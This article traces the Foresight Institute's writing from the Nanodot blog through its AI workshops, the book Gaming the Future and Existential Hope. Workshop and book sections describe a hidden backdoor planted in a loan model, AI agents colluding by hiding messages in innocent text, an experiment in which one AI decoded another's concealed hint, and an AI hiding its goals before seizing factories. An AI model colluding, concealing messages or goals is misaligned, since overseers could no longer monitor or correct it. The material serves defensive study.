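# The Foresight Institute's blog on secure AI, existential hope and frontier technology

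## The institute and its first blog, Nanodot (from 2000)

The Foresight Institute is a nonprofit in San Francisco that promotes emerging technologies and works on ways to keep them safe. Christine Peterson and the engineer K. Eric Drexler founded it in 1986; some accounts add a third founder, James C. Bennett. They set it up to prepare for molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build materials and machines by placing atoms and molecules precisely. The institute now lists six areas of work: secure AI (computer security, cryptography, privacy and cooperation applied to AI), neurotechnology, longevity biotechnology, nanotechnology, space, and "existential hope", the chance of an event that makes humanity's long-term prospects much better.

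The institute's founding idea came from Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, also published in 1986. He described molecular machines, which he called assemblers, that would build products atom by atom and could copy themselves. If they worked, people could have cheap solar power, cures for most diseases and almost any manufactured object for about what wood costs. But a machine that escaped and fed on living matter might copy itself until little of the biosphere remained, an accident that people in the field call "gray goo". Drexler thought humanity's chances would be better if someone developed and spread a sound set of ideas before the public became aware of the technology. The institute's press release *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) quoted that passage to explain why the institute existed.

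Peterson, who studied chemistry at MIT, also proposed the term "open source software". She did so in February 1998, while programmers were discussing how Netscape should release its browser's source code. The older term, "free software", made newcomers think of the price. Eric Raymond, the programmer who did most to spread her phrase, also came to Foresight's meetings, and the institute's first weblog owed much to that circle of programmers.

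Foresight's writing is now spread across several sites. Its website carries reports, recordings, podcasts and a book, *Gaming the Future*, and its staff write two newsletters on Substack. A July 2026 copy of the website's blog page contains menus but no posts. Many of the old posts, some undated, survive on a separate site that the institute uses for events.

### A weblog on Slashdot's software

The Foresight Institute's first blog opened in May 2000 without a name. A staff member who signed himself Dave asked readers to suggest one with up to three syllables, because the server's numerical address did not "roll trippingly off the tongue". In two updates, both in the institute's archive, he adopted a reader's suggestion, ForeSlash, and then warned that it might not last. By June the site was called Nanodot.

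Both names refer to Slashdot, a news site where programmers submitted links and argued about them in the comments. Foresight ran the same software, Slash, and in June 2000 it called Slashdot "our parent website". The two groups had met in person. Slashdot cofounder Jeff Bates appears in the photographs of the institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), a meeting for its paying members.

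Many posts began when a reader, often under a nickname such as WillWare or Nanogirl, sent in a link with a few sentences of explanation. An editor wrote a headline, added a joke in Slashdot's house style about which "dept." the item came from, and printed the reader's text as a quotation. Sometimes the editor also replied. When a reader called waynerad sent in a column by John C. Dvorak that made fun of worries about robots, the editor added that even his barber understood Moore's law (the long exponential fall in the cost of computing) better than Dvorak did.

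Other readers then commented, moderation gave each comment a score, and a menu let visitors list the highest-scoring comments first. The editors also used the scores as a rough poll. In the Foresight Institute archive for May 2000, they invited readers to suggest improvements to the site in comments and promised to be guided by each suggestion's score.

Early posts covered a wide range of subjects, including a Cornell device for sorting DNA fragments, a New Zealand economist's scheme for bonds that pay out when a government meets a social goal, and a short story about waking from cryonic suspension. AI appeared in the first month, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, sent in the announcement of his own paper. *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* discussed how to build a program that could understand and rewrite its source code.

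Nanodot was a small operation, judging by the Foresight Institute's technical notices. Dave and the institute's chief information officer, Ben Harper, moved the site to version 2.0 of Slash, found a hardware fault while doing so, and kept readers out for about a week. They also discovered that the nightly and weekly headline emails were not being delivered. In January 2004, Scout Archives' *Nanodot* (2004), an entry in a librarians' guide to the web, still described a site where visitors could comment and vote in polls. By 2009 Nanodot ran on WordPress, the standard blogging software, and staff wrote most of the posts under their own names. J. Storrs Hall, who signed himself Josh, approved each newcomer's first comment by hand. The surviving archive shows ten posts per page, and the posts from May 2000 are on page 346, so Nanodot and its successors published roughly 3,500 posts.

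### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Nanodot's first long argument was about an essay published a month before the blog opened. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) argued in Wired magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might lead to human extinction. Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He had spoken at Foresight's first conference in 1989 and attended its gathering in the spring of 2000.

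Joy argued that a bomb goes off only once, but a robot, engineered organism or nanomachine that copies itself could get out of control after a single release. Nuclear weapons also need rare materials and large plants, whereas small groups could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. Drexler had proposed protecting the biosphere with a kind of immune system made of nanomachines, but Joy answered that it might itself attack the biosphere. He concluded that the only alternative was relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". As a precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. He conceded that checking compliance would take inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets.

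The editors posted a series of replies that spring and summer. Glenn Reynolds, a member of the Foresight Institute's board, argued that dangerous uses may have the advantage early on but that mature technology can contain them, so limits that slow constructive work would lengthen the "window of vulnerability". Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist and Foresight adviser whom the editors quoted at length, argued that if 99.99 per cent of developers obey a ban, the other 0.01 per cent will be the ones who build the technology. The editors also posted a reply by the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, which they filed under "relinquishment-regarded-as-harmful". He doubted that anyone could judge inventions in advance when people still could not agree whether cars had been good for society.

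Merkle makes a good argument against relying on a ban alone, but he goes too far in saying that any ban short of a complete one would be "not effective at all". The few who ignored a ban would have to work without everyone else's money, staff and published results, so even an incomplete ban would delay them. Whether the delay helps depends on whether defenders or attackers make better use of it. Reynolds assumed that defences would catch up if researchers were free to build them, while Joy thought that destructive uses were far easier and that no defence would come soon enough. Nobody in 2000 had a way to measure this, and both sides mostly just asserted their answers.

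The editors took the dangers seriously. In May they asked members to read Robert Freitas's long technical analysis of gray goo before the gathering, and in June the institute published safety guidelines from a workshop held the year before in Monterey, California. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, writing in Communications of the ACM, pointed out that these guidelines were themselves a form of relinquishment, since they asked researchers not to build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. So Foresight objected more to how much Joy wanted to relinquish than to relinquishment itself. After the attacks of September 11, Foresight's own circle acknowledged an obvious gap in the guidelines. *Nanotechnology*, a Kurzweil Library essay addressed to the Foresight community, said that they mainly dealt with accidents and that blocking deliberate abuse was the harder problem.

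Nanodot gave some room to dissenting views. When an essay by Chris Phoenix in favour of "some" regulation dropped off the front page, the Foresight Institute published a new post to keep the discussion going. Years later, in *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk*, Peterson reported Joy's newer view that technology alone cannot solve a problem of managing technology, and recommended the talk to readers whether or not they agreed.

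### Too close to science fiction

Scientists had a different complaint. In June 2000 the Stanford biophysicist Steven Block told nanotechnology's enthusiasts, through Wired News, to wake up. He thought Drexler and the futurists around Foresight owed too much to science fiction. Peterson softened Nanodot's item about him after a former conference chair asked her to, and the Foresight Institute version includes a request that readers not send Block rude email, because "he makes some good points". Criticism from Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, was harder to accommodate. In the summer of 2000 the editors had quoted him as an ally on the urgent need for nanotechnology. In 2001 he argued in Scientific American that assemblers could not exist, because their fingers would be too fat to fit where the chemistry happens and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler, Hall, Merkle and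 others replied that many reactions need only one "finger", and that the ribosome, which makes proteins in every living cell, already builds by positioning molecules, so neither problem could be fundamental. Nanodot carried Drexler's open letter to Smalley on 20 April 2003, and McCullagh (2003) passed it on to his own mailing list in *Eric Drexler on nanotechnology warnings*. Smalley gave his best answer that December, when he objected that ribosomes work in water and make proteins but cannot make steel or a silicon crystal, and asked what chemistry would do the same job in the dry, rigid machines Drexler had in mind.

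The ribosome shows that building by position is possible. It does little to show that Drexler's version is practical, and on that question his critics have fared better over time. The physicist Richard Jones explains in Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter* that at the scale of a cell everything jitters, surfaces cling and water behaves like syrup, so successful designs borrow from biology and look nothing like small clockwork. Three decades after Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), a writer in Chemistry World found no sign of his version. The statistician Cosma Shalizi began his notebook page *Nanotechnology* (1995) as a believer. In July 2026 he added that he did not think the field had gone elsewhere because people were "too dumb or hide-bound" to follow Drexler, though he still recommends *Engines of Creation* as serious speculation. By December 2009 the Foresight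 Institute was posting about who owned the word "nanotechnology", which could by then mean a coating on stain-resistant trousers.

### Hall and the price of a mind

AI took up more of Nanodot once Hall was writing regularly. In a year-end message to readers, *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, he predicted that nanotechnology and AI would begin to have major effects outside the laboratory within a decade or two. The Foresight Institute's list of posts from spring 2009 shows him several parts into a series on the "Singularity", the supposed point past which machines smarter than people make the future unforeseeable. Hall disliked the word because he thought some things about the near future were quite foreseeable.

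In the Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement* (2009), Hall summed up a workshop session on the economics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The speakers were the roboticist James Albus and the economist Robin Hanson. Hall wrote that if a human-level AI costs a million dollars in 2020, it will cost a thousand in 2030 and one dollar in 2040.

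Each decade divides the price by 1,000. Ten halvings divide it by 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 1,024, which is nearly the same, so Hall's machine gets cheaper by half every year. He called this a Moore's law rate, but people quote Moore's law with halving times of anything from one to two years, and over twenty years the choice matters a great deal:

| Price halves every | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
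| 12 months | $1,000,000 | $977 | $0.95 |
| 18 months | $1,000,000 | about $9,800 | $97 |
| 24 months | $1,000,000 | $31,250 | $977 |

Hall discussed human-level AI in 2020 as a hypothetical. He began with "if", treated the million dollars as a supposition and added "give or take a decade". But he asserted that nobody will hire a person when the equivalent costs a dollar, so people will not be able to live by working and everyone will need some capital. Albus had a detailed scheme for providing that capital, which Hall described but did not quite endorse. Peterson suggested calling the prospect "early retirement", and Hall adopted the name. The argument depends on machines replacing workers completely. If a machine does nine-tenths of a job, somebody is still employed to do the rest, perhaps at a higher wage.

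Hall did give dates in a sequel, the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement — how soon?*. He started from an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The retina makes about 10 million detections a second at 100 computer instructions each, or a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the retina's circuitry, so, rounding up, it needs about 100 trillion instructions a second. Hall thought this might be ten times too high, so he used a range of 10 to 100 trillion. At $2,500 per trillion on the graphics chips of the day, hardware to match a brain already cost between $25,000 and $250,000. He wrote that by 2020 it would cost a few hundred dollars, or at most a few thousand.

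That last step does not fit the earlier post. Halving every year from 2009 gives $12 to $122 by 2020. Halving every two years gives about $550 to $5,500, which is close to Hall's figure, so he seems to have used the faster rate for the striking example and roughly the slower one for the estimate. For software, he took Kurzweil's date of 2029 as an upper bound and expected it sooner. He predicted that the 2020s would have cheap, narrow AIs working as maids and chauffeurs, and more expensive ones that could learn new concepts. By about 2030, he expected most AIs to be more intelligent than most people. Of the AIs he predicted, the maids have been the slowest to arrive.

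### The day the climate blogs came

Nanodot's one documented surge in readership came from a post about climate change, not AI. Hall wrote *Some Historical Perspective* in December 2009, shortly after someone released climate scientists' private emails (the "Climategate" affair). He believed that established scientists had used authority instead of argument against Drexler's machines, and he suspected climate scientists of doing the same. To make the point, he plotted temperatures from a single ice core in central Greenland over longer and longer periods, until the recent rise looked small. He accepted that carbon dioxide is a greenhouse gas and that the climate was warming. But he called the idea that human emissions alone could explain the warming "probably poppycock", and said the same of Smalley's "fat fingers" objection to Drexler's machines.

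Climate sceptics copied the graphs from site to site. By 10 December the graphs had reached local television, in News 9's *Hockey stick observed in NOAA ice core data* (2009). Hall reported in the Foresight Institute's *What Foresight is about* that a single day had brought 10 per cent of the past three months' pageviews, about ten times an ordinary day's share, but he gave no absolute figure. In the same post he introduced the newcomers to Foresight's ideas, including the claim that nanotechnology could push economic growth to 70 per cent a year and make climate change look trivial.

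Hall's argument drew Nanodot's largest known audience but was one of the blog's weakest, because graphs of temperatures at one spot cannot support a conclusion about the causes of global warming. Honeycutt (2011), in *Crux of a Core, Part 1*, traced the graphs' misuse across the web back to Hall and compared it to reading the thermometer on a back porch and claiming to know the world's average temperature. Richard Alley, a principal investigator on the ice-core record, told him that it "is GISP2, not the world", using the core's name. Honeycutt was a little unfair in writing that Hall never hinted at this limitation, since Hall did mention "that one spot". Hall's data also stop 95 years before "the present", which in such records means 1950, so they end in 1855, before most of the industrial emissions in question.

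### The last regular posts

By the mid-2010s, Nanodot's AI category had come to cover varied subjects, including amateurs who designed RNA molecules in an online game and software for working out protein structures. It also included an obituary of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an adviser from the Foresight Institute's earliest days. The latest event with a firm date in the category is a talk on AI that Julia Bossmann, then the institute's president, was to give in May 2016.

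The blog then covered Peterson's interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, about the risks from insecure computers, nanotechnology and AGI. The next post was about blockchains and the risks of emerging technologies, and its writer remarked on how far the blog had moved from DNA and molecular machinery. Neither post has a date in the archive. Regular posting on AI therefore ended some time after May 2016, when computer security had already taken nanotechnology's place. From 2017 the institute published its arguments about AI in workshop reports.

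## Workshop reports and the case for multipolar AI (2017 to 2024)

In March 2017 the institute presented a paper, "Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks", at a conference on catastrophic risk in Los Angeles. Peterson wrote it with Mark S. Miller, a computer scientist who designs secure programming languages, and Allison Duettmann, later the institute's chief executive. "Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks" now treated nanotechnology as one of three dangers. The same year the institute held its first meeting on AGI strategy, because some researchers had begun to expect AGI sooner. Its summary of the meeting puts cybersecurity first among the risks discussed. In 2018 participants discussed the United States and China. Making AI safe would require solving hard problems in ethics, security and alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend), which would take time, so they wanted developers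 to coordinate early, before a race gave everyone a reason to cut corners on safety.

Any reader could join in on Nanodot, but the institute chose the guests for these workshops, and staff or session chairs wrote the reports. A typical report lists the participants with their employers, summarises each talk in a paragraph, and describes projects that small working groups drafted. The 2019 meeting also followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Readers learn what each session concluded, but rarely who disagreed or why.

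### Getting rivals to cooperate (2019)

The one-day meeting of June 2019 was about how AI developers and governments that saw each other as adversaries could begin to cooperate. Its report, *Artificial General Intelligence* by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, lists guests from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Brain and several safety organisations. Brian Tse, of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, proposed starting with Chinese developers, since laboratories could work together on preventing accidents and misuse even while their governments quarrelled. More than ten organisations outside China worked on making AGI beneficial, but few inside China did, and nothing connected the two groups. His next step was to set up an initiative to connect them.

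Pindar Wong, who works on blockchains in Hong Kong, proposed a more technical idea called "Proof of Training". AI chips would produce a mathematical record of how developers trained a model, and developers who kept good records would earn tokens. If a developer's token earnings suddenly jumped, everyone else would see that a breakthrough might be under way, and negotiators could try to slow or pause the work. Wong's session listed slow blockchains and weak incentives to take part among the obstacles. A worse problem is that the tokens count only recorded training, so a laboratory that wanted to hide a breakthrough would have a strong incentive to train on chips that kept no record.

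Robin Hanson, who had spoken at the session on early retirement ten years before, led a discussion of what could go wrong if many AI systems rose together and none took over. His group ranked "small kills all", the possibility that ever smaller groups could destroy everyone else, as the most urgent worry, followed by people losing influence and then permanent conflict. The action item was to explore insurance against robots taking most jobs.

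Most of the next steps in the report's summary have nobody assigned to them, and some are very vague, such as "explore scenario planning". The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, described the same problem with more than two dozen project ideas from a meeting in Puerto Rico earlier that year. About half or more still had no clear leader or no institution behind them. He thought there were plenty of ideas and volunteers but few capable leaders.

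Computer security took up a single paragraph, a note on a talk by the computer scientist Alan Karp, but the later workshops grew from that paragraph. Its action item, more definite than most, was that designers of any system that manages permissions should build it from the start to give each part the least privilege it needs.

### Cryptography and security (2022 to 2024)

Miller hosted the next workshop in the series in 2022. The guest list in the Foresight Institute's *2022 Crypto, Security, AI Workshop* includes AI researchers and people from Worldcoin, Protocol Labs, the Filecoin Foundation and Miller's own company, Agoric, all of which build on blockchains. Their tools are appealing because cryptography can let parties who do not trust each other cooperate on a narrow task, whereas the 2019 plans needed rivals to trust each other or at least sign an agreement. Some of these companies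 stood to gain from the case for cryptography, and Agoric and the Filecoin Foundation helped sponsor the workshops in 2023 and 2024.

In July 2023 sixty guests met at the Internet Archive in San Francisco. According to Duettmann, Peterson and Miller's *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (2023), they asked how cryptography and security can protect cooperation among people, and how the same tools can extend to people and AI systems.

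Matjaz Leonardis, of Oxford, gave a talk that cast doubt on answering the second question by inspection. If a bank hires a contractor to train a model that decides on loans, the contractor can plant a back door that lets anyone who knows the secret get the answer they want by slightly altering an application. Training involves many random choices, and the contractor hides the back door in choices that only look random, so the bank cannot detect it. Leonardis had yet to explore whether the method extends to more complex models. If it does, rivals could open their models to one another and still be unable to rule out a back door.

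Lewis Hammond, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, separated the problem of making an AI agent loyal from the problem of getting loyal agents to work well together. The second problem matters when, for example, two companies each send an agent to negotiate. If both agents cooperate, each company gains 3, and if both compete, each gains 1. If only one competes, its company gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Competing gains more whatever the other agent does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two perfectly loyal agents both compete and produce a total of 2 when 6 was possible. The "price of anarchy", one of the measures Hammond discussed, divides the best possible total by the worst stable one, which gives 6 ÷ 2 = 3 here.

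Participants voted on the projects that working groups proposed. One winner, "Preventing Collusion", dealt with AI agents that cooperate against human interests, perhaps by hiding messages in innocent text. The group wanted to catalogue the methods of collusion, run simulations to find which conditions encourage it, and test remedies such as replacing agents often so that they cannot build partnerships. Its members recognised that the remedies might also block useful cooperation and that tools for detecting collusion could be used for surveillance. The institute used the occasion to announce a grant programme for such work.

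Participants in the May 2024 workshop discussed which goals would make a multipolar future safe, meaning one in which many people, institutions and AI systems hold power and none dominates. They also discussed which security techniques would serve those goals and what practical obstacles stood in the way. The talks in the Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024) are more concrete than those of 2019. Keri Warr, a security engineer at Anthropic, explained how to make it hard to steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Large models take up terabytes, and a small part of one is of little use to a thief, so Warr proposed limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Stealing two terabytes would take 33 minutes at a gigabyte a second but 23 days at a megabyte a second, which would give defenders time to notice.

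Aguirre spoke that year about controlling AI through its chips, because only a few companies make them, whereas anyone can copy software. Countries would agree on limits, and cryptographic features in the chips would verify and enforce them, much as an owner can remotely disable a stolen iPhone. This fits poorly with the rest of the programme, because whoever controls these features has power over everyone who depends on the chips.

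Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, gave a talk on what alignment among many agents should aim for. It was the talk closest to the workshop's theme, but the summary printed under his name is a copy of the one for Jeffrey Ladish's talk on deepfakes.

Seven working groups proposed projects. One wanted AI tools that find security holes in open-source software and write patches for them, and it planned next to recruit security experts and adapt existing models. Another proposed a platform based on secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result together while each keeps its own data secret. An examiner could use it to test a company's model without seeing the weights or revealing the test to the company. Although the workshop was about multipolar futures, a third group proposed a centralized plan, in which the riskiest models would run only at an international computing centre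 modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

### *Gaming the Future*

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson (2022) set out the theory behind these workshops in a book, published in print and on Substack. They had discussed a draft at the 2019 meeting. The Foresight Institute ran a weekly online book club on it. A simplified version, Duettmann's *Gaming the Future* (2024), appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Some of the praise on the Foresight Institute's page for *Gaming the Future* comes from people who gave seminars for the book, including the AI researcher Peter Norvig and the novelist David Brin.

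The authors begin by noting that people want different things, that future AI systems may want stranger ones, and that nobody knows how to rank all these goals. But people usually agree to a deal only if they expect to gain from it, so voluntary deals tend to be Pareto improvements, which leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. Duettmann's *2. Skim the Manual* (2025) describes civilization as a vast network of such deals. A customer can post a parcel without knowing anything about lorries or sorting machines, and the clerk need not know what is inside. Because the network combines knowledge that no single person has, the authors call it a superintelligence that already serves human interests. As evidence, they cite declines in violence and in extreme poverty, which affected nine in ten people around 1820 and about one in ten in 2015.

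Those figures show progress but cannot establish that voluntary exchange caused it, because governments took on policing and schooling over the same two centuries, partly by compulsion. The ethical step also needs more argument, because a factory and its customers can both be happy with a deal that fills the neighbours' air with smoke. The text does call its principle a rule of thumb, though, and mentions pollution among civilization's unsolved problems.

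Next they argue that better technology can widen cooperation. Contracts and money let strangers trade. Smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, could let them trade without a court. AI agents could widen cooperation further. Alice might instruct her agent to release her work as soon as Bob's arrives, and Bob could read the agent's code beforehand to check that it will.

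The third premise is that cooperation needs defence, because it fails if somebody can simply take what they want. For the physical world, the Foresight Institute's *7. Defend Against Physical Threats* proposes "multipolar active shields", systems in which many parties watch for attacks and also watch each other. The idea resembles Drexler's immune system of nanomachines. The closing chapter, *7. Iterate the Game: Racing Where?*, admits that a physical enforcement mechanism departs from the authors' preference for order that nobody designs.

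The last premise brings in AI systems as new participants. The usual plan in AI safety is to give one very powerful system the right values. The Foresight Institute's *9. Welcome New Players* argues that this is too hard and too dangerous, and compares the problem to the one James Madison faced in helping to design the US Constitution. Madison set institutions against each other so that none could become a tyrant, rather than looking for a perfect ruler. In the same way, AI systems with different goals and limited powers could hold each other in check, and people could trade with them.

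### How object capabilities work

The book's most precise proposal concerns computer security. Most computers give a program all the permissions of the user who runs it. A program run only to sort a list can therefore delete every file the user owns if it is faulty or malicious. *5. Uphold Voluntarism: Digital Defense* compares this to giving a delivery company the keys to your house so that it can collect one parcel.

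Under the alternative, object-capability security, the sorting program starts with almost no access. When the user chooses a list, a trusted part of the system gives the program a reference to that one file. The program cannot forge references, and it can act on the file only by making requests through the one it was given. If it needs help from a second program, it can pass the reference on, but it cannot pass on access it never had. An attacker who takes over the program therefore gains access only to the list. ariadne.space's *delegation of authority from the systems programming perspective* (2022) gives much the same account, and Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn.

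A grid with a row for each program and a column for each file shows the gain. Ten programs that can all reach 1,000 files make 10,000 squares in which a fault could do damage. If each program holds references to only three files, 30 squares remain. The paper proposes repeating this at every level, from whole machines down to small pieces of code, and illustrates the idea with a fractal that loses a ninth of its remaining area at each step. Ten steps would leave (8/9)¹⁰, or about 31 per cent, of the original area. The paper also warns that nobody knows how to measure the real quantities, and that old software inside a sealed compartment can still wreck anything else in that compartment.

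seL4, a small operating-system core, is a working foundation for this. It has a computer-checked proof of its security, and a team of hired attackers made no progress against it. A sound proof holds however clever the attacker is, which matters a great deal if the attacker may be an AI. But the proof assumes hardware that hasn't been tampered with, and the authors think the US National Security Agency has probably already made chip companies install secret trapdoors. Aguirre's remote controls would add another thing to trust. Attackers can also trick people into handing over a capability as easily as a password. And companies have so far preferred to keep insecure software, because replacing it is expensive and attackers usually target somebody bigger.

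### Races, collusion and a single winner

The book argues that many powerful actors can avoid a race by separating competition over intelligence from threats of violence. Nobody can opt out of an arms race, because the other side's weapons are a threat. Without that threat, the book argues, AI developers are ordinary competitors and their customers benefit. But ordinary competitors can also neglect safety to sell first, which was a worry at the institute's 2018 meeting. At the 2024 workshop Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed a "race to the bottom" among the risks of having many developers under different regulators, though she also expected more varied defences. The book's best remedy is a scheme in which outside evaluators check models against shared standards without learning how the models work. Using such privacy technology on a large scale would be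 prohibitively expensive for now, as the book acknowledges, and a developer in a hurry could refuse to join.

They acknowledge that collusion is a harder problem for them. They describe an experiment in which researchers gave an AI system bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to reveal it. When asked about the shares, the system made a remark about clouds on the horizon that puzzled human readers, but a second AI system decoded it correctly. They also cite work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on agents that read each other's source code and prove how the other will act. Such agents might cooperate where people could not, but they might also make deals that leave people out. Human cooperation depends partly on shame and on our being poor liars, and the authors expect it to be difficult to build anything similar into machines. A commenter on *When Does Competition Lead to Recognisable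 Values?* argues more bluntly that people's cooperative habits make them exploitable once fast, selfish replicators arrive.

The book offers vigilance and the hope that society will "grow into" a solution. It also relies on reputation, since agents that misbehave lose future partners. Reputation needs lasting identities, but the 2023 group on collusion had identified these as a factor that may help agents conspire, and nobody at the workshops resolved this conflict.

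The authors' arguments about attack and defence are persuasive for software but much less so for everything else. They point out that perfect walls are possible only in the digital world, because in the physical world a stronger force can always break through. Their best tool therefore does nothing against an engineered virus or a swarm of drones. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* describes an AI system that conceals its goals, gains control of factories and then strikes all at once, and it stresses that complex systems are hard to audit for hidden goals. Active shields are supposed to stop such an attack, but they would have to recognise it in time. In 2019 Hanson's group asked whether the balance really is shifting towards attackers, and the later reports do not answer that question.

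The remaining case is one system that becomes far more capable than the rest, and the authors make a good argument that nobody should try to build one. If a nuclear power believes that a rival is about to gain permanent control of the world, it has a reason to strike first, even if the belief is false. *The Singleton Paradox*, an article on military affairs, likewise warns that such a system could end war or start a catastrophic one. But this argument does not itself prevent such a system. The authors' model for prevention is collective security, as in the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which gave outside powers the duty to defend the settlement. (They name Spain and France, but the guarantors were France and Sweden.) Such a coalition works only while its members together are stronger than the aggressor and have time to act. The authors accept the first condition, writing that the shared expectation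 of voluntary dealing can collapse if one entity grows until the rest of the world is "not much bigger". They say less about the time needed to act. Nathan Helm-Burger, a reader who admired the chapter on voluntary cooperation, thought slow adoption was the plan's key weakness.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recommends keeping advanced AI in many hands, but through governments, which would spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries in advance. This seems more likely to work than waiting for secure software to win in the market, though it requires the kind of political agreement that the institute's writers had moved away from after 2019.

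Even if no system takes over, people may have little left to bargain with. The authors respond with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that someone who is better at everything still gains by specialising and trading. The principle guarantees a gain from trade but not a living wage. If an AI can do a person's work for a dollar, as Hall once imagined, the person can still find customers by charging ninety cents, but may starve on that income. The authors also mention human cruelty to other animals, which they blame on the lack of any voluntary framework between species. They hope people can set up such a framework with AI systems while people still have the power to do so.

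## Existential Hope and its readers (2018 to 2026)

While the workshops focused on keeping AI from going badly wrong, Duettmann set up a website in 2018 about what people should aim for. She called it Existential Hope, a name taken from a short report by two Oxford researchers, who had arrived at the idea while trying to define its opposite, existential risk.

### What the term means

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) defined an existential catastrophe as an event that loses a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability and added up. This definition covers more than human extinction. If a totalitarian regime permanently took over the world and a volcanic eruption killed everyone thousands of years later, the regime would have done most of the damage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's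 definition handles this case, because it includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord used expected value because Bostrom's definition has trouble if people keep a slight chance of escape, since their potential has then shrunk without disappearing.

An event can also raise expected value. "Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" calls a very large rise an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and calls the chance of one "existential hope". The origin of life was probably an early example of a eucatastrophe. Suppose that a good future is worth 100, that every other future is worth nothing, and that the good future has a 20 per cent chance. The expected value is 0.2 × 100 = 20. If a treaty or invention raises the chance to 60 per cent, the expected value rises to 60.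 That event would be a eucatastrophe even though the good future would still have a 40 per cent chance of not happening.

If the treaty has only a 10 per cent chance of happening, the original expected value of 20 already includes that chance, because 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 15.6 is about 20. When the treaty fails, expected value falls to 15.6. Missing a great opportunity is therefore a real loss, even though nothing visible happens.

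Existential hope in this sense differs from optimism, which is a belief about what will happen. A pessimist who gives the good future a 20 per cent chance may see a great deal of existential hope because that chance could rise so much, whereas someone who is 95 per cent sure of it has almost no room for improvement. Pluralistic's *How the Light Gets In* (2026) makes a similar distinction, and calls optimism "a subgenre of fatalism" because it implies that things will improve whatever anyone does.

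In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes eucatastrophes as events as good as existential catastrophes are bad, and discusses how useful the notion is in practice. Under this stricter description, whether a eucatastrophe is possible depends on how good the future is already expected to be. On a scale from 0 for extinction to 100 for the best possible future, an expected value of 20 leaves 80 points to gain and 20 to lose. If the expected value is 60, only 40 points can be gained, so no event could be as good as extinction would be bad.

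In Forethought's *Better Futures*, William MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent, but expects a surviving civilization to achieve less than a tenth of what it could. If we round these figures to 80 per cent and a tenth, the expected value of the future is 8 out of 100. Making survival certain would raise it to 10, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 16. This is a good reason to think about flourishing as well as survival, but the calculation leaves out how hard each improvement would be, and people at least know roughly what preventing a pandemic involves.

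The Foresight Institute uses the term more loosely. *What if the future could actually be good?*, its introduction for new subscribers, defines existential hope as "the belief that we can build a future" in which humanity flourishes. Such a belief can motivate people, but it can't be compared with a risk the way a probability can. The introduction does keep the main difference from optimism by stating that good outcomes aren't guaranteed and depend on what people choose to do.

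### From a website to a newsletter

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit where Aguirre works, was using the phrase by the end of 2018. For *Planning for Existential Hope* (2018), it interviewed six people about how a divided world could start moving towards a future that works for everyone. Foresight's own website collected things that people said gave them existential hope, from art to scientific papers. A member of the team that later redesigned the site called it "long dormant" in *What would you say gives you a feeling of existential hope*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. The team wanted to turn the site into a map of hopeful projects with a monthly email.

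In February 2023 the institute held a workshop in San Francisco, with Toby Ord and Robin Hanson among the speakers. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) summarises the talks and prints six scenarios that the participants wrote. One describes families living in spaceships with fish ponds and zero-gravity sports. In another, old people can travel over the countryside on flying electric bicycles, among drone birds. In "Good Singularity", the signs of progress after ten years include fewer wars and higher approval ratings for Congress, and after fifty years the world is peaceful and just.

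These scenarios are pleasant but thin. Their writers name problems such as privacy and the concentration of AI in a few companies, and then mostly state that society will have solved them. The last scenario describes a "Pareto-optimal utopia where everyone benefits", which misuses the economic term. An arrangement is Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing. A world in which one person owns everything can meet that test, because any gift to the others would leave the owner with less.

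The programme also produced a podcast and a series of posts called "Hope Drops". In 2025 it launched a free online course with the Future of Life Institute. Duettmann and Beatrice Erkers, who runs the programme, introduced the course in the Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future*. Students spend an hour and a half learning to design a future in which AI has gone well. Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* also offered $10,000 in prizes for worlds submitted by the end of June 2026. The judges wanted imagination, coherence, hopefulness and some path from the present. One lecture covers how to attack your own scenario to find its weaknesses, an exercise that would have improved the 2023 scenarios.

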